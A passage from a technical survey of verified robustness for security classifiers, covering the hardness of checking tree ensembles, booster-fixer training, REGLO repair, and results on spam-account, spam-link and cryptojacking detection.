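A similar shortcut works for stability. The defender finds the largest change that the feature can cause in each tree and adds these changes up. For the link share in the toy Twitter classifier, the two trees give 2.0 + 0.9 = 2.9, which is also the exact answer. With more trees, the total is often too high, because there may be no single account that produces the largest change in every tree.

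### How hard the check can get

Many of these questions are NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the model's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*, study whether changing chosen features can change a classifier's decision. Checking this takes polynomial time for a single tree, but they prove that it is NP-hard for ensembles of trees of depth three, even if only one feature may change.

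The proof builds an ensemble of trees from a logic puzzle, in which the task is to decide whether m conditions such as "A or not B or C" can all be true at once. Each condition becomes a tree that outputs 1/m if the condition is true and −1 if it is false. The outputs add up to 1 if every condition is true. If any condition is false, the total is at most −1 + (m − 1)/m, which is negative. One of the conditions is that an extra feature, used nowhere else, is switched on. Switching this feature off changes the decision for some input only if all the other conditions can be true together. A fast method for checking the ensemble would therefore also solve every such puzzle quickly, and solving these puzzles is known to be NP-hard.

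*Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* (Varshney, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extends the hardness result to trees of depth one, which each make a single test. A short argument shows why even ensembles of such simple trees can be hard to check. Given a list of whole numbers and a target t, we can build an ensemble whose score starts at −t and in which each number has its own feature, which adds that number to the score if it is present. One more feature, which an attacker can easily add, subtracts 0.5. Adding it changes the decision from malicious to benign only if the numbers already included add up to exactly t. Finding such a selection is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-hard.

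Stability is easy to check for this classifier because the cheap feature always changes the score by 0.5. In any ensemble of depth-one trees, each feature's effect does not depend on the others, so we can check stability and monotonicity one feature at a time. High confidence and redundancy depend on the whole score and can still be hard to check. In deeper trees, a feature's effect may depend on many others, so we can no longer check stability and monotonicity by looking at each feature separately. The solver can still ignore trees that never test the changed feature, because they cancel out of the difference F(x) − F(x′).

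NP-hardness also concerns the worst case. The subset-sum example is difficult only if the numbers have many digits. If all leaf values have three decimals and scores lie between −100 and 100, there are only 200,001 possible scores, and a program can keep a list of the scores that some input produces.

### Model sizes and run times

Recent tools handle much larger ensembles than the ten-tree models of 2021, although they answer different questions.

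| Work | Question | Size of ensembles | Reported performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2021 | Does the property hold? | up to 10 trees, depth 5 | solving is the slowest part of training |
| Chandra and colleagues, 2025 | Does the score rise and fall again within a small range? | up to 1,000 trees, depth 8 | most cases solved within about 1.5 hours |
| Varshney and colleagues, 2026 | Can chosen features change the decision? | up to 800 trees, depth 8 | large improvements over earlier tools |
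| Naik and colleagues, 2026 | How many boxes are sensitive to chosen features? | 10 to 100 trees, depth 3 to 6 | 1,552 of 3,194 cases solved within 30 minutes each |

The second row refers to *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (2025), in which Chandra, Gupta and colleagues define a glitch as three inputs that differ only in one feature, where the input with the middle value scores higher or lower than both of the others. A glitch violates monotonicity whether the defender requires the score to rise or fall with that feature. They found glitches in almost every published model they examined, so defenders cannot expect ordinary training to produce monotone classifiers.

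Their program has three copies of the variables, one for each input. They compared Gurobi with Z3, a solver that combines logical reasoning with arithmetic. On one benchmark, Gurobi took an average of 0.78 seconds per feature and Z3 took 1,149 seconds. On ten of the 15 models, Z3 did not finish for any feature. For the two models with the most features, Gurobi found a glitch in 503 cases, proved that there was none above the chosen size in 206, and ran out of time in 23. The last two figures matter most for a guarantee, because a solver can stop at the first counterexample but must rule out every possibility to prove that none exists.

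Chandra and colleagues also write that no known tool checks tree ensembles for monotonicity. That is a mistake, because the verifier of Chen and colleagues does so, and Chandra and colleagues cite the paper that describes it.

Ahmad and colleagues translate the trees into constraints for a different kind of solver and report that their method is about ten times faster than the best earlier tools. The user can require high confidence both before and after the change in classification, for example from 98% "malicious" to 98% "benign". Proving that no such change exists is weaker than proving the high confidence property, because a high-confidence "malicious" could still change to a low-confidence "benign".

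Counting is harder than finding one counterexample, which helps explain why Naik and colleagues solved only about half of their cases. Their models had between 18 and 4,597 cut-offs. The best existing counting program solved 721 cases, less than half as many as they did. Their counts are approximate, and in the experiments each had at least a 90% chance of being within 10% of the true number.

Varshney and colleagues point out that earlier tools often returned counterexamples far from any training data. Their method searches for realistic counterexamples by keeping the inputs close to the data. The results are more useful for understanding a model's weaknesses, but the method cannot replace a check over every input, because attackers can choose unusual inputs.

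A verifier can safely exclude inputs that cannot exist, such as accounts whose unique-link share is larger than their link share. This takes one more linear constraint for each cut-off that the two features have in common, requiring the unique-link share to be below the cut-off whenever the link share is. However, with these inputs excluded, monotonicity in each feature no longer guarantees monotonicity in several at once, as explained in the discussion of monotonicity.

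### Two copies of a neural network

For a neural network, a complete check is much harder. Many networks are built from units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. Such a network is a different linear function for each pattern of active and inactive units. The cryptojacking network of Chen and colleagues has two layers of 200 such units, so there are up to 2⁴⁰⁰ patterns for one input and up to 2⁸⁰⁰ for a property that compares two inputs. The score also varies within a pattern, so 0/1 variables alone cannot describe the network. This helps explain why Chen and colleagues searched their networks for counterexamples but did not try to verify the networks.

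Verifiers for networks usually calculate bounds on the outputs instead. But analysing the two copies separately ignores the fact that their inputs are almost the same. Suppose a network computes 5x for x between 0 and 1, and the second input is at most 0.01 larger. Each output lies between 0 and about 5, so separate bounds show only that the outputs differ by at most about 5. Tracking the difference directly shows that they differ by at most 0.05. Athavale and colleagues (2026) pass both inputs through the network together and bound the difference between the two copies at each layer.

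Another option is to use a network that is easier to check. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) converts the inputs to bits and uses networks made of logic gates, such as AND and OR. Comparing two copies of such a network is again a finite problem about 0s and 1s. The guarantee covers input changes up to a whole number of steps on the converted scale, so the size of the changes it covers depends on how coarse the conversion is.

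### What a proof assumes

A counterexample is easy to confirm by running the classifier on both inputs, but an "infeasible" result is harder to check because it relies on both the solver and the program that wrote the constraints being correct. Tree verifiers could have errors like those that Tobler and colleagues found in certifiers for neural networks.

The solver also works with approximate arithmetic, and typically accepts a constraint if the error is below about a millionth. It cannot handle the strict inequality F(x) > F(x′), so the program must require a violation of at least some small size. A proof may therefore miss smaller violations. This rarely matters for stability with a constant of 8, but it can matter for monotonicity, which forbids any decrease.

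Rounding can have a larger effect. Naik and colleagues round leaf values to three decimals, which changes each value by up to 0.0005. In a model with 100 trees, this could change the difference between two scores by up to 0.1. For two of their datasets they counted differences above 0.05, so rounding could in principle change which boxes count. The deployed classifier also rounds when it adds up its trees' outputs. This cannot break monotonicity if every tree is monotone, because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, but it could cause a tiny violation if only the exact sum is monotone.

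Other assumptions concern the feature extractor. For a feature that takes only whole numbers, Chen and colleagues use a single variable for the tests x₅ < 0.2 and x₅ < 0.3, because both tests give the same result for every whole number. If a bug or a software update makes the extractor output 0.25, the proof does not cover that input.

An account with no tweets has a link share of 0/0, which is treated as a missing value and does not belong to any box. At each test, XGBoost sends missing values down a default branch set during training, so the account may get a score that no numeric link share would produce. A spammer can easily delete every tweet, so the verifier must include "missing" as a possible value, or the extractor must replace it with a number.

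## Training until the property holds

A counterexample can help repair the classifier, most simply as extra training data. *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) uses a verifier to look for inputs that violate monotonicity when paired with a training example, gives each such input that example's label, and adds it to the data for the next round. The network may still violate monotonicity, because an extra example only changes the loss. Chen and colleagues (2021) instead turn each counterexample into a constraint that the classifier must satisfy. Their method, booster-fixer training, continues until the verifier finds no more counterexamples.

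### One tree at a time

The method takes training data, a list of properties and a number of rounds:

1. Start with no clauses and no constraints.
2. The booster fits one new tree to the errors of the current classifier, writes each leaf as a clause and adds these clauses to the ensemble.
3. The verifier searches for a counterexample to any of the properties. If there is none, go back to step 2 for the next round, or return the classifier if this was the last round.
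4. If there is a counterexample, the fixer turns it into a constraint on the clauses' activation values and adds it to a list.
5. The fixer retrains the clauses subject to all the constraints on the list. Go back to step 3.

If the classifier never passes step 3, the method reports failure.

### From a counterexample to a constraint

In Chen and colleagues' stability example, cutting the link share of an account with 2,000 followers from 0.9 to 0.223 changes its score by 1.31, where the defender allows 1. One version of the account satisfies only clause 1 and the other satisfies only clause 3, so their scores are R₁ and R₃. The fixer adds the constraint

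|R₃ − R₁| ≤ 1.

Any other pair of accounts that satisfies the same two clauses has the same two scores, so the constraint repairs the violation for all such pairs at once.

The fixer then trains by projected gradient descent, which alternates between an ordinary training step and a projection. The training step adjusts the classifier to reduce its errors, ignoring the constraints. The projection then replaces the activation values with the nearest ones that satisfy every constraint. Suppose a training step gives R₁ = −0.45 and R₃ = 0.95 (invented values). They are 1.40 apart, 0.40 more than the constraint allows, so the projection moves each by 0.20, to −0.25 and 0.75.

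Monotonicity leads to similar constraints. In the small cryptojacking classifier of the previous section, a page scores R₂ = 1.8 with one web worker and R₃ = 1.1 with three. The constraint is R₂ ≤ R₃, and the nearest values that satisfy it are R₂ = R₃ = 1.45.

High confidence is harder to enforce. A violation has F(x) ≥ 3.89 and F(x′) < 0, so the fixer could either lower the first score or raise the second, and a projection cannot easily handle that choice. The stronger maximum score decrease property avoids the choice because it is a single linear inequality, F(x) − F(x′) ≤ 3.89. However, it also excludes some acceptable repairs. If the scores are 4 and −1, lowering the first to 3 would be enough for high confidence, but the drop would still be 4, which exceeds 3.89.

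These constraints never contradict each other, because setting every activation value to zero satisfies them all. Such a classifier would be useless, so the difficulty is satisfying them without losing too much accuracy.

If a model is simple enough, a defender could write down all the constraints in advance, without counterexamples. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, did this for linear models with one input. A straight line violates a linear limit most at one end of the input range, so two constraints per property are enough. Under the stricter of two error limits, 72% of the models satisfied their properties after this direct repair, compared with 58% and 30% for two methods based on counterexamples. A ten-tree classifier can have 10²⁰ boxes, far too many to list, so the fixer adds only the constraints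 that the verifier shows to be necessary.

### Smoothing the rules

The fixer also adjusts the conditions inside the clauses, which gradient descent cannot do directly. Raising a cut-off on the link share from 0.60 to 0.61 changes nothing unless some training account lies in between, in which case the score jumps. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and does not show which way to move the cut-off.

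Chen and colleagues solve this with continuous logic networks, which Ryan, Wong and colleagues (2019), in *CLN2INV*, developed for a different purpose. Ryan and colleagues wanted to learn loop invariants, which are statements that remain true however many times a program repeats a loop. They replace each true-or-false condition with a number between 0 and 1. For the condition x < η, it is

1/(1 + exp(B(x − η + h))),

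where B controls how steep the transition is and h is a small positive offset. To combine conditions with "and", the network can multiply their values. A clause then contributes its activation value times this product.

Here is the condition "link share below 0.6" with B = 50 and h = 0.02:

| Link share | Exact condition | Smooth value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | true | 0.98 |
| 0.59 | true | 0.38 |
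| 0.60 | false | 0.27 |
| 0.70 | false | 0.002 |

A clause might add −0.5 to the score when this condition and one other are both true. If their smooth values are 0.98 and 0.99, the clause contributes about −0.49. Small changes to the cut-off now change the score slightly, so gradient descent can adjust the cut-off.

Ryan and colleagues prove that the smooth values approach 1 for true formulas and 0 for false ones as h shrinks to zero and B × h grows without limit. In the table, B × h is only 1, and at a link share of 0.59 the smooth value is below one half even though the condition is true. The smooth classifier can therefore satisfy a property that the exact one violates, so the fixer restores the exact conditions after training and the verifier checks the result again.

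### Why the result need not be a tree

In a tree, the two branches of a split share one cut-off. Once the booster has written the leaves as separate clauses, each clause has its own copy of the cut-off, and gradient descent can move the copies independently, so the clauses can stop being the leaves of a tree. Suppose one clause requires a link share below 0.6 and its neighbour requires 0.6 or more. If training moves these cut-offs to 0.58 and 0.62, an account with a link share of 0.6 satisfies neither clause, and neither adds to its score. If training moves them to 0.62 and 0.58 instead, the same account satisfies both.

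This freedom lets the fixer repair a violation by changing how the clauses overlap as well as the values they add.

### What training guarantees

A classifier that booster-fixer training returns satisfies every property on the list, because the verifier checked the final version and found no counterexample. Crude smoothing or poorly converged gradient descent can slow training and reduce accuracy, but they cannot invalidate the proof, which depends only on the verifier. DL2's penalty-based training had no such final check.

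It is less obvious that the loop must end. The fixer uses counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, a program-generation technique in which a checker repeatedly finds inputs that break the current candidate. Boetius and colleagues point out that the termination results for this technique require a finite set of possible inputs. A classifier with fixed cut-offs effectively meets this condition because it has finitely many boxes. But training moves the cut-offs and so changes the boxes, which means the termination results may not apply.

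A constraint may therefore fail to remove the counterexample that produced it. Suppose training gives R₁ = −0.5 and R₃ = 0.5, which satisfy |R₃ − R₁| ≤ 1, but also moves a cut-off in clause 2, whose value is R₂ = −0.6. The account that satisfied only clause 1 now satisfies clause 2 as well, so its score is −1.1, while the other version still scores 0.5. The scores differ by 1.6, so the verifier may return the same two inputs again.

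The repeated counterexample now gives a new constraint, |R₃ − R₁ − R₂| ≤ 1, because a different set of clauses is active. The loop must still end if the fixer keeps all its constraints and every projection satisfies them exactly, because the same pair of clause sets can then never cause a violation twice. With k clauses there are 2ᵏ possible sets and so at most 4ᵏ pairs, wherever the cut-offs are.

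That is little help in practice, because ten trees of depth five can have 320 clauses, and 4³²⁰ is more than 10¹⁹². A defender has to set a time limit, and training may reach that limit without producing a verified classifier.

Keeping old constraints can also reduce accuracy. After the cut-offs move, it may no longer be possible to get from clause 1 to clause 3 by changing the link share. The constraint on R₁ and R₃ is then unnecessary, but it still restricts training. The fixer could drop it, but the violation might then return, and the argument for termination would fail.

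For the same reason, the final classifier need not be the most accurate one with the required properties. Boetius and colleagues prove that counterexample-guided repair gives a best possible model if it finds the best model at each step and eventually stops. Each step uses only some of the constraints that the property implies, so no model satisfying all of them could do better than the one found at that step. This argument doesn't work if the list contains leftover constraints that the property does not imply.

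### When repair can go on forever

Boetius and colleagues also give a simple model for which the loop may never end. The model outputs θ − x for an input x between 0 and 1, and the property requires that the output is never negative. The smallest θ that satisfies this is 1. But each repair chooses the smallest θ that removes the counterexamples found so far, and the verifier may return any violation. If it returns 1/6, 1/4, 3/10 and further values approaching 1/2, each repair sets θ to the latest value, so θ stays below 1/2 and the loop never ends. If the verifier returned the worst violation, x = 1, one repair would be enough.

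Booster-fixer training avoids this problem because each constraint covers a whole pair of clause sets, rather than one of infinitely many inputs as in the linear model.

The problem may also be rare in practice. When Boetius and colleagues repaired networks for aircraft control and digit recognition, the process usually finished sooner if the verifier stopped at the first counterexample than if it looked for the worst one. Stopping early required more repairs, but each search was faster. They left open whether repair always ends for ordinary neural networks with a bounded input range.

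### Shortcuts and their side effects

Retraining every clause after each counterexample is slow, so Chen and colleagues use several shortcuts. One is to repair only the newest tree. For trees of depth five, the fixer then adjusts at most 32 activation values, instead of up to 320 for all ten trees. If the classifier satisfied the properties before the booster added this tree, a repair always exists, because setting the new tree's values to zero restores the earlier classifier.

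With this shortcut, the early trees can use up most of the change that a property allows. Suppose the stability constant is 8 and, with the existing trees, changing the link share can already move some account's score by 8. The new tree cannot increase that movement, even if doing so would improve accuracy much more than the earlier trees' use of the link share did. Retraining all the trees together could divide the allowed change among them better.

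Another shortcut is to withhold low-cost features from the first few trees. Early trees usually make the largest corrections, so most of the score then depends on followers, account age and other high-cost features, which leaves fewer violations to repair. The high confidence property is also less likely to hold only vacuously.

The classifier loses accuracy on spammers whose costly features look ordinary. Only the later trees can use the cheap features that identify these spammers, and few training rounds remain by then.

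Chen and colleagues also schedule when each property applies during training. Starting some properties in later rounds gives the fixer fewer violations to repair at first, but it can make repairing only the newest tree impossible. Suppose the first trees let a cheap feature move a score by 10, and then a stability limit of 8 takes effect. The new tree must cancel at least 2 of that movement for every affected account, and its 32 leaves may not be able to do so. The fixer would then have to change the older trees too. Whatever the schedule, the final check has to cover all the properties together, because repairing one can break another.

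### The cost of training

The median training time was 25 minutes for detecting cryptojacking pages, 29 hours for spam accounts and three days for spam links, while training an ordinary XGBoost model took about a minute. The three training sets contain 2,800, 36,000 and 295,870 examples, so the slower tasks have more data to train on after each counterexample. They also have more features and larger classifiers, which can make each search by the verifier much harder.

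A defender has to repeat this training at every update. This matters most for spam, because Lowd and Meek found that frequent retraining was the only effective remedy against good words. The link classifier takes three days to train, so a defender could not update it daily on one machine. The old classifier can stay in use during retraining, but it may miss new kinds of spam.

Using the complete verifier less often could save time. Until the property holds, each check only has to find a counterexample, and a faster, incomplete search can often do that. Boetius and colleagues tried this on a digit-recognition network, running a gradient-based attack first and the verifier only when the attack failed. The attack was about ten times faster than the verifier and greatly shortened the repair. Tree ensembles have no useful gradients, but the smooth version of the classifier does, so a similar search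 might work there.

### Repairing a neural network

REGLO, the repair method of Fu and colleagues, starts from a trained neural network and changes only its last layer of weights. It searches for the steep regions that any violation requires. If the output may change by at most 5 when the input changes by at most 0.1, these are regions with a slope of more than 50. In a network made of linear pieces, the slope is constant within each piece, so an integer program can search for the steepest piece, exclude it and search again. (A steep piece may be too small to contain a violation, so this search can flag harmless pieces as well.)

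REGLO then looks for the smallest change to the last layer that keeps the output within the limit on all the pieces it has found. This change may make other pieces steeper, so REGLO searches again, and each later repair also covers the pieces found earlier. The process must end because there are finitely many pieces and changing the last layer does not move the borders between them. This simple argument does not apply to the fixer, because its cut-offs move.

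Fu and colleagues also prove that every repair step has a solution, but this is a weak result because setting all the weights in the last layer to zero makes the output constant, which always satisfies the limit. Choosing the smallest possible change discourages this solution, but shrinking the weights still counts as a repair, even when it mostly reduces the scale of the scores.

They compared REGLO with booster-fixer training on the three security tasks, using Chen and colleagues' published code. Both methods had to satisfy only the small neighbourhood property.

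| Task | Method | True positive rate | False positive rate | Running time | Property satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptojacking pages | REGLO | 98.51% | 2.19% | 3.11 seconds | yes |
| Cryptojacking pages | Booster-fixer | 98.40% | 2.20% | 138.9 minutes | yes |
| Spam accounts | REGLO | 94.64% | 9.19% | 3.5 minutes | yes |
| Spam accounts | Booster-fixer | 87.1% | 2.3% | stopped after 24 hours | no |
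| Spam links | REGLO | 98.95% | 1.4% | 8.7 minutes | yes |
| Spam links | Booster-fixer | 99.40% | 5.80% | 129.5 minutes | yes |

REGLO was clearly much faster. But the failure on spam accounts is weak evidence against booster-fixer training, because the 24-hour limit was shorter than Chen and colleagues' median of 29 hours for that task.

Fu and colleagues conclude that REGLO does not compromise accuracy, but in detecting spam accounts it would raise about 92,000 false alarms per million benign accounts, four times the 23,000 from the unfinished booster-fixer model. Part of this difference may arise because Chen and colleagues gave malicious accounts a low weight in training to reduce false positives. The two classifiers also effectively use different thresholds, so neither is better on both error rates. A fair comparison would set both to the same false positive rate.

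The limits may also have differed for spam links. Fu and colleagues give 10 as the largest allowed change in the output, whereas the property in Chen and colleagues' paper allows 15. If Fu and colleagues used 10 for REGLO, their network met a stricter limit.

REGLO also covers fewer kinds of property than booster-fixer training. It limits how much the output can change, which is enough for stability and small neighbourhood. It does not cover monotonicity, which depends on the direction of the change, or high confidence, which depends on the scores themselves. Booster-fixer training handles all four and can enforce several at once.

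REGLO's full guarantee requires searching all the steep pieces, which takes too much computation for large networks. For those, Fu and colleagues search by random sampling, which can leave some violations unrepaired. In an experiment on credit decisions, they wanted a person's age to change the output by at most 0.01 and repaired 30 randomly chosen areas. Accuracy fell only from 76.6% to 75.6%, and the proven upper bound on the change fell from 12.5 to 0.29. But an attack on the repaired network still found a change of 0.028, so the property did not hold.

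Better verifiers could help, since REGLO needs one to calculate how much the output can change. The branch-and-bound method of Fukuda and colleagues checks the same kind of limit but does not repair networks that fail. *WARP* (2026) repairs transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, but its guarantee is local. For each repaired example, the correct label scores higher than every other label by a set margin. A Lipschitz constant converts this margin into a radius within which the label cannot change, measured in the network's internal representation of the text.

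## Results on spam accounts, spam links and cryptojacking pages

Chen and colleagues used booster-fixer training to produce 15 classifiers for three detection tasks, and their verifier confirmed every property they had trained for. On cryptojacking pages, a single guarantee barely reduced performance. On spam accounts, the guarantees mostly reduced the detection rate, by one to five percentage points. Performance suffered most on spam links, where every guarantee came with nearly twice as many false alarms or more.

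### The three datasets

| Task | Examples | Features | Training set | Test set | Classifiers trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptojacking pages | 4,000 | 7 | 2,800 | 1,200 | 5 |
| Spam accounts | 40,000 | 15 | 36,000 | 4,000 | 6 |
| Spam links | 422,672 | 25 | 295,870 | 63,401 | 4 |

For each task, Chen and colleagues trained one classifier per property. This gave five classifiers for accounts and four for each of the other tasks, because redundancy applies only to accounts. For pages and accounts, they also trained a combined classifier that satisfies all the task's properties. The limits for stability, small neighbourhood and high confidence are those given in the discussion of these properties.

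The web pages come from *Outguard* (2019), a cryptojacking detector by Kharraz, Ma and colleagues. Half of the pages are malicious, and together these use 12 families of mining libraries.

The spam account data is much older. For *Seven Months with the Devils*, Lee, Eoff and Caverlee (2011) ran 60 decoy accounts on Twitter for seven months, which attracted 36,000 candidate spammers. They also sampled ordinary Twitter users at random. Chen and colleagues took their 40,000 accounts from the resulting dataset.

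The links come from 15.8 million tweets that Kwon, Baig and Akoglu collected for a 2017 paper. Spammers reuse the same redirecting servers, so their links tend to belong to larger networks of connected addresses. Chen and colleagues measured this in the dataset and required the score to rise with the size of the network and six similar features.

### Spam accounts

In the tables below, XGBoost is the ordinary boosted-tree baseline, and monotone XGBoost is the same model trained with the library's monotonicity option. The other rows show logic ensembles from booster-fixer training.

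| Account classifier | True positive rate | False positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 87.0% | 2.3% | 98.98% |
| Monotone XGBoost | 86.7% | 2.7% | 98.87% |
| Monotonicity | 83.2% | 3.2% | 97.30% |
| Stability | 86.0% | 2.1% | 98.48% |
| High confidence | 86.1% | 2.6% | 98.31% |
| Redundancy | 85.5% | 3.2% | 98.17% |
| Small neighbourhood | 83.9% | 2.5% | 98.33% |
| All five properties | 81.6% | 2.4% | 98.14% |

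Judging by the published accuracy figures, about half of the 4,000 test accounts are malicious, so one percentage point in the detection rate is about 20 accounts. The small losses for stability and high confidence could therefore be partly due to chance, but the combined classifier's loss of 5.4 points is too large to be explained by chance.

Chen and colleagues call the effect of the five properties modest, which is true for false alarms, but the effect on missed spam looks larger. The baseline misses 13.0% of spam accounts and the combined classifier misses 18.4%, about 40% more. If 5% of accounts were spam (Twitter's disputed 2022 upper limit for bots among its monetizable users), the combined classifier would miss 2,700 more spammers per million accounts than the baseline and raise 950 more false alarms.

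The combined classifier also has only six trees, while the baseline has ten, so some of the loss may come from its smaller size. Chen and colleagues do not report a six-tree baseline that would separate the two effects.

### Spam links

| Link classifier | True positive rate | False positive rate | AUC | False alarms per million benign links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 99.0% | 1.5% | 99.83% | 15,000 |
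| Monotone XGBoost | 99.4% | 1.7% | 99.85% | 17,000 |
| Monotonicity | 96.3% | 3.5% | 98.55% | 35,000 |
| Stability | 92.9% | 3.3% | 98.18% | 33,000 |
| High confidence | 97.6% | 5.4% | 98.65% | 54,000 |
| Small neighbourhood | 97.1% | 2.8% | 99.34% | 28,000 |

The high confidence classifier raises 39,000 more false alarms per million benign links than the baseline. If one link in a thousand is malicious, as in the earlier example, less than 2% of its alarms are real, compared with about 6% for the baseline. The stability classifier has fewer false alarms but misses 7.1% of malicious links, seven times as many as the baseline. These differences are too large to be due to chance in a test set of over 63,000 links.

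All these figures use a threshold of zero. An operator would raise the threshold until the false positive rate was tolerable, but Chen and colleagues do not report how many malicious links each classifier would still catch at that point. The AUC, which does not depend on the threshold, gives a partial answer. The baseline ranks a benign link above a malicious one in 0.17% of random pairs, and the high confidence classifier does so in 1.35%, eight times as often. Moving the threshold would therefore not eliminate the loss in performance. But the AUC averages over all false positive rates, including ones that no operator would accept, so it cannot show how large the loss would be at, say, 0.1%.

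### Cryptojacking pages

All four single-property classifiers caught every malicious page in the test set with a false positive rate of 0.3%, matching the XGBoost baseline. Chen and colleagues instead compare them with an ordinary neural network, which had a false positive rate of 0.2%. The test set has about 600 benign pages, so the difference is a single page.

The combined classifier also caught every malicious page, but its false positive rate was 3.2%, or about 19 pages. This rate would matter in practice because cryptojacking is rare. *Outguard* scanned the million most popular websites and found 6,302 that were cryptojacking. If that count were exact and a classifier caught them all, a false positive rate of 0.3% would produce about 3,000 false alarms, and about two thirds of all alarms would be real. A rate of 3.2% would produce nearly 32,000 false alarms, and only one alarm in six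 would be real.

Raising the combined classifier's threshold might recover most of this loss. The combined classifier and the one trained only for stability have the same AUC to five decimal places. Unless that is a misprint, they probably rank the test pages in almost the same order, and the stability classifier achieves 100% detection at 0.3% false positives. A higher threshold would not affect monotonicity, stability or small neighbourhood, which do not depend on the threshold. High confidence does depend on it, but that guarantee is vacuous here.

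### Monotonicity is cheaper with a specialised method

Monotonicity is the only property for which Chen and colleagues could compare their method with others that also guarantee it. Each cell below gives the true positive rate and then the false positive rate.

| Monotone classifier | Spam accounts | Spam links | Cryptojacking pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone XGBoost | 86.7% / 2.7% | 99.4% / 1.7% | 99.8% / 0.3% |
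| Generalised monotonic neural network | 86.0% / 3.9% | 98.8% / 2.6% | 99.8% / 0.2% |
| Logic ensemble | 83.2% / 3.2% | 96.3% / 3.5% | 100% / 0.3% |
| Neural network, no negative weights | 78.3% / 2.5% | 98.0% / 6.9% | 99.7% / 0.2% |
| Linear model, no negative weights | 70.1% / 2.4% | 93.2% / 18.6% | 97.7% / 0.2% |

Monotone XGBoost has lower error rates of both kinds than the logic ensemble for accounts and links. On links it produces half as many false alarms, and it even catches slightly more spam than XGBoost without the constraint. When the required directions agree with the data, as they do here, the constraint excludes few useful classifiers and may prevent some overfitting.

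The difference probably comes from when each method applies the constraint. XGBoost considers it when choosing each split, so it can pick a different split if the best one would violate monotonicity. In booster-fixer training, the booster chooses splits without the constraint, and the fixer then has to repair the result.

The account results support this explanation. The classifier with all five properties is monotone too, and it has fewer trees, yet its AUC is higher than that of the logic ensemble trained only for monotonicity (98.14% against 97.30%). Monotonicity itself therefore cannot be what held the second classifier back. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the order in which the combined classifier's trees were allowed to use the features:

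1. The first tree uses only features that no property restricts.
2. The second and third trees use everything except low-cost features.
3. The fourth and fifth trees use everything except features with a required direction.
4. The sixth tree uses all features, and the fixer then repairs all five properties.

They suggest that a similar schedule would improve the monotonicity classifier. The link results show the same pattern: the classifier trained for high confidence also satisfies stability, and it has a higher AUC than the classifier trained for stability alone. The losses in these tables are therefore partly due to an imperfect training method, and a better method might provide the same guarantees with smaller losses.

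For a defender who needs only monotonicity, the specialised method is the better choice, and it is also much faster. Booster-fixer training is worth the extra time only for the other properties, which Chen and colleagues say no earlier method could guarantee.

### Keeping cheap features or dropping them

The spam-link classifier that used none of the four cheap features detected 79.9% of malicious links, while the high confidence classifier, which uses them only in its last four trees, detected 97.6%.

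The advantage of keeping the features may be smaller than 18 points at equal false positive rates. Chen and colleagues give no false positive rate for the 79.9%, and the high confidence classifier owes some of its extra detection to a false positive rate of 5.4%. The advantage is still real, since the AUC is also higher with the features kept (98.65% against 96.08%).

The classifier that ignores the four cheap features also gives stronger protection against changes to them, because changing all four has no effect on its detections. The high confidence classifier guarantees only that a detection with confidence of at least 0.98 survives a change to any one of them. Nobody knows how many of its detections a determined spammer could evade.

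Keeping the features can still be the better choice, depending on how many spammers change them. In the worst case, every spammer who changes the cheap features escapes the high confidence classifier. If a share a of spammers do this, the classifier catches 97.6% × (1 − a) of malicious links. Ignoring the difference in false alarms, this is more than 79.9% as long as a is below about 18%. Above that share, the classifier stays ahead only if its guarantee preserves a substantial number of detections. The share would probably grow after deployment, because spammers adapt to what works.

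### Tightening the stability limit

Chen and colleagues trained three account classifiers with different stability constants to show how a stronger guarantee affects the error rates.

| Stability constant | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 86.0% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 83.5% | 3.1% |
| 2 | 83.3% | 2.9% |

Almost all of the loss occurs between 8 and 4. Detection falls by another 0.2 points (about four test accounts) between 4 and 2, and the false positive rate also falls slightly. Three classifiers are too few to establish a smooth trade-off.

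Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger robustness lowers the true positive rate, but their experiment measures how well this training method performs under a tighter limit. It doesn't measure how much detection is lost by making evasion harder. Dividing every score of the first classifier by four would also have given a constant of 2, with the same 86.0% detection and 2.1% false positives, and the classifier would have been exactly as easy to evade.

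The high confidence classifier gives a better idea of how much accuracy is lost in exchange for protection. A stability constant of 2 is small enough to ensure that a detection with confidence 0.98 survives one cheap change. The classifier trained directly for high confidence provides the same guarantee with a higher detection rate (86.1%) and a lower false positive rate (2.6%). The tighter stability limit also restricts score changes for low-scoring accounts, where a defender may not need any restriction.

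### Random splits and drift

Chen and colleagues argue that global properties matter because deployed inputs differ from the data a defender has collected. But they split each dataset at random, so the test examples come from the same period and sources as the training examples. The detection rates therefore apply only if the inputs don't change. A fairer test would train on earlier data and test on later data, then compare how quickly the ordinary and guaranteed classifiers deteriorate.

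A random split may also make the tasks too easy. Pages that use the same mining library almost certainly appear in both the training and test sets, so the 100% detection rate does not measure how well the classifiers would recognise a new library. Several link features describe the whole network a link belongs to, so two links from one spam operation can have the same values for these features, and a random split can put one link in each set.

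A more specific problem with the account data is that simple rules can classify most of it correctly. In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) studied the full collection of 22,223 spam accounts and 19,276 ordinary ones, and found that a single decision tree that applied at most two tests to each account reached 91% accuracy. The ten-tree XGBoost baseline of Chen and colleagues reached 92.2%, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because the features and training settings differ.

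The account's creation date was an important feature in the small tree. Hays and colleagues suggest that this reflects how the data was collected. The decoys attracted spammers who were active at the time, and Twitter tends to suspend such accounts quickly, so very few of the spam accounts were more than a month old when collection began. The ordinary users' accounts had no such age limit.

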